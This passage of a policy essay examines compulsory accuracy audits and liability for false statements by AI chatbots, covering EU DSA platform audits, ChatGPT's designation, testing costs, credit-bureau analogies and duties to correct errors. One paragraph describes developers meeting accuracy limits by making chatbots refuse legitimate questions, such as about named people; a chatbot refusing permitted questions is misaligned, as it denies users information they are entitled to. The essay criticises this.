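Auditors who admitted the limits of their work could make a platform look worse. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) compared the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in *Beyond the Checkbox*. KPMG acknowledged that it could not establish whether TikTok's controls over recommendations had worked throughout the year, and TikTok received a negative conclusion. EY stated that it had validated "with reasonable accuracy" YouTube's method of telling minors from adults. EY gave no error rate and did not describe how it had validated the method, but YouTube received a positive conclusion.

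When EY audited Facebook and Instagram, it accepted the age users gave as proof of their age. A chatbot's auditor could similarly accept the developer's own definition of a hallucination and find very few hallucinations as a result.

The audits did produce some useful information. Holznagel points out that they revealed companies' internal standards. Facebook, for example, did not regard a user as a frequent offender until the seventh violation in a year. The Commission imposed the clearest penalty so far in December 2025, when it fined X €120 million for breaching transparency rules, but it relied on its own legal findings rather than the audits.

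### ChatGPT's first compulsory audit

The DSA now applies directly to a chatbot. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine and gave OpenAI until the end of November to comply, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, say that 159.1 million people use ChatGPT's search function and that the new duties apply to that function, so it is unclear how far an audit will cover answers ChatGPT gives without searching.

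Audits of the first platforms appeared about 15 months after the platforms' duties began. On the same timetable, ChatGPT's would appear in early 2028. The auditor will have to consider whether OpenAI has properly assessed risks to elections and public health, which false answers can create. The DSA does not require an error rate, but it allows auditors to run experiments on algorithms. An auditor could therefore ask ChatGPT several thousand questions about voting and publish the results. If the auditor follows the earlier reports, however, the audit will cover OpenAI's paperwork in more detail than ChatGPT's answers.

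Neither mandate provides good evidence that compulsory checks reduce harm. Supporters can fairly reply that both had avoidable faults. New York required numbers but let employers decide whether the law applied to them. The EU clearly listed the companies covered but required few numbers. A test for false statements is more promising because it could define both who is covered and what is measured, but it would still need a trial. A regulator could measure error rates for a year before the rule takes effect, then compare products it covers with similar ones that are exempt.

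### How a mandate could backfire

Passing an audit can give users too much confidence in a tool. Gerchick and colleagues found that one New York auditor declared tools to have "passed" even when demographic data were missing for most applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that firm reported a failure.

If people trust a model too much because it passed an audit, they can cancel out a real improvement in its accuracy by checking its output less. Suppose 2% of a chatbot's claims are false and a journalist checks 80% of all claims. False claims that go unchecked then make up 0.4% of the total. If a mandate halves the error rate to 1% but the journalist now checks only 40% of claims, unchecked false claims rise to 0.6%. Publishing error rates for each kind of question, instead of a single pass result, would give the journalist a better idea of what still needs checking.

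Developers may also improve their systems only enough to meet the threshold. In New York, nearly all the ratios in the first published audits were above 0.8, although the law did not require this. Some employers may have adjusted their tools, while others may have withheld poor results. Compulsory publication would prevent employers from withholding results, but not from adjusting their tools just enough to meet the threshold. Under a 1% limit, a developer with an error rate of 0.9% would have no legal reason to reduce it further, although it would still have a commercial reason if the rate were published.

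A developer can also meet an accuracy limit by making its chatbot refuse more questions. It could prevent accusations like the one against Walters by blocking every question about crimes by named people. The chatbot would then also refuse to explain what Richard Nixon was accused of, which Henderson and colleagues cite as an example of something ChatGPT got right. A limit on needless refusals helps, but only for the kinds of question in the test.

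Rules can also become outdated faster than lawmakers can revise them. In *Governance-as-Code*, Paul and Nandy (2026) give the hypothetical example of a credit-advice chatbot whose hallucination rate rises from 4% to 9% three weeks after its assessment. The developer has updated only the documents the chatbot searches, and Paul and Nandy argue that this would not trigger a new assessment under the EU's AI Act. Lawmakers could put the duty to test and retest in the statute and let an agency update the test questions, the limits and the triggers for retesting.

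### What testing would cost

There is no sound estimate of what a full dataset audit and release test would cost a chatbot developer. Paul and Nandy report that their automated system for checking compliance with the AI Act cut audit labour by about 75% in two companies' deployments and reproduced all the findings of a manual audit. The results are encouraging, but the researchers tested their own system, and on only two products.

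A rough calculation shows where the money would go. Suppose a test has 3,000 questions, each costs a dollar to run, and a person takes five minutes to grade each answer. Two experts also spend 15 minutes each preparing every question and its answer. If labour costs $100 an hour, the bill looks like this:

| Task | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing questions and answers | 1,500 | $150,000 |
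| Running the questions | – | $3,000 |
| Grading | 250 | $25,000 |
| Total | 1,750 | $178,000 |

Leading developers would hardly notice this expense, but it could stop a small company from releasing a product. Preparing the questions is most of the cost, so a regulator could reduce the burden by writing one set for each use and sharing it among developers. The regulator would have to replace the questions regularly as they leaked. Dataset audits are harder to share because each developer's data are different.

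Whether the benefit justifies the cost depends heavily on how many people use the product. Suppose the test leads a developer to cut its error rate from 2% to 1%. If the product answers ten million questions a year, the test prevents 100,000 wrong answers at a cost of $1.78 each, not counting the cost of fixing the product. If it answers 10,000 questions, the cost is $1,780 for each wrong answer prevented. That might be worth paying to prevent a wrong answer about a drug dose, but not one about film trivia. A mandate should therefore depend on the number of users and the likely harm as well as on revenue or computing power, the only criteria in the American frontier laws.

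Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, so its developer cannot control what other companies later add, such as instructions, search tools or further training. For these models, it makes more sense to require the test from whoever offers a finished product to the public. The original developer could still have to document and audit its training data, since later companies usually can't.

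### Liability for false statements

The law could make developers pay for the harm they cause instead of requiring checks in advance. Henderson and colleagues oppose both broad immunity and broad liability. They want courts to look at how a product works, and the law to encourage safer designs, such as quoting sources directly, searching before answering and declining to answer when uncertainty is high. They write that hallucination "isn't a problem of bad inputs", which is a reason not to rely on dataset audits alone.

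A chatbot's design could affect whether its developer is liable. Section 230, an American law, generally protects websites from liability for what other people publish on them. A developer has a better claim to this protection if its chatbot only quotes web pages than if it writes its own accusations.

The advantage of liability is that nobody has to predict the failure. But the victim has to discover the statement, afford a lawsuit and, under American defamation law, prove fault. Broad liability would also encourage developers to block all questions about living people.

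### A duty to correct errors

In October 2025 the activist Robby Starbuck sued Google over repeated false output about him, including accusations of sexual assault and invented criminal records. The case continued despite Google's arguments that users had triggered the statements, that Starbuck could not name anyone who had relied on them, and that the company had warned of inaccuracies.

In *What Starbuck v. Google Reveals About AI Liability*, published in The Regulatory Review, James Andrews compares these arguments with those American credit bureaus made before 1970. The bureaus called themselves passive compilers and claimed they could not verify their sources. Congress responded with the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which required bureaus to follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy", disclose their sources, and reinvestigate or delete disputed items. In 1996 Congress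 also imposed duties on the companies that supplied the data.

Andrews proposes similar duties for AI, which would fall on whoever can verify the information. If nobody can trace a claim to an accountable source, the developer would be responsible. Andrews also reports that the credit industry adapted without the disruption critics had predicted, partly by dropping unverifiable gossip from neighbours and employers.

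The comparison with credit bureaus is limited because a chatbot's false claim may not come from a stored entry that the developer could delete. The developer could instead block the claim in the chatbot's output and test whether it returns under different wording. That would help someone like Starbuck, who complained of repeated falsehoods, but it would do little for Walters, because the accusation against him did not recur. People also can't inspect what a chatbot will say about them in advance, as they could with a credit file, because it may generate the false story only when someone asks.

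### A duty to tell the truth

Wachter and colleagues propose a broader duty to tell the truth. They are concerned with "careless speech", meaning confident answers with subtle errors, oversimplifications or bias, more than with obvious hallucinations. They argue that such answers gradually damage science, education and public debate. They surveyed EU law and found that existing duties to tell the truth mostly apply to particular professions, sectors or state bodies. Their model for extending these duties is a German ruling that held Google liable for defamatory autocomplete suggestions.

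One proposal would require developers to align models with the truth through open, democratic processes and to draw on a representative range of sources. This would cover misleading answers that contain no invented facts and would therefore pass a narrow hallucination test.

The difficulty is deciding what counts as true. China's standard already asks developers to bring output closer to "mainstream perception", which could penalise an accurate but unpopular answer. A democratic process and a range of sources would reduce that danger. Wachter and colleagues accept that removing all hallucinations and half-truths before release would require an exhaustive, widely accepted body of knowledge. A regulator could probably enforce only the parts of the duty they propose that examiners can check against a record.

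### Reporting incidents

Several laws on advanced AI already require developers to report serious incidents. A similar duty could cover false statements confirmed to have caused serious harm, such as an invented criminal record or a dangerous medical instruction. Reporting would cost less than testing every product and could reveal failures that examiners had not thought of.

Reports would not show how common a failure is, because a popular product will generate more reports than an unreliable one that few people use. New York's experience also suggests that a regulator should not depend on the public to complain. When *Null Compliance* was published, its researchers knew of no complaints under the hiring law. Candidates had little way of knowing whether an employer should have published an audit. Developers would therefore need to report incidents they discover themselves.

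### Should a passed audit protect a developer in court?

Developers can reasonably argue for some legal protection. A company that pays for a thorough audit and publishes the faults it finds may give opponents more evidence to use in court than a company that never looks. *Null Compliance* describes this problem in New York, where employers who publish a bias audit get no protection from discrimination claims. The researchers calculated a maximum penalty of $547,500 a year for ignoring the law and noted that a discrimination case could cost much more. Some employers may have decided it was safer not to publish.

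Full immunity for developers that pass an audit would leave victims uncompensated for failures the audit missed or didn't cover. It would also make a lenient auditor more valuable to developers. Even a good product will harm some people, since a 1% error rate on ten million answers means 100,000 wrong answers.

California's SB 813 sensibly treats a qualifying audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence. The audit's weight should depend on how closely it matches the failure in the case. If examiners had given thousands of unreadable links to the version of ChatGPT that Riehl used and found very few invented summaries, that would be good evidence that OpenAI had taken care over this problem. A test of historical dates, or an audit showing that OpenAI had licences for its data, would be almost no evidence of that care.

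A court should also consider what the developer did with the results. A developer that found a high error rate, reduced it and retested the product has a much stronger defence than one that found the same rate and released the product unchanged. To encourage developers to disclose faults, lawmakers could specify that publishing a fault is not in itself an admission of negligence, while still letting victims use the test results as evidence.
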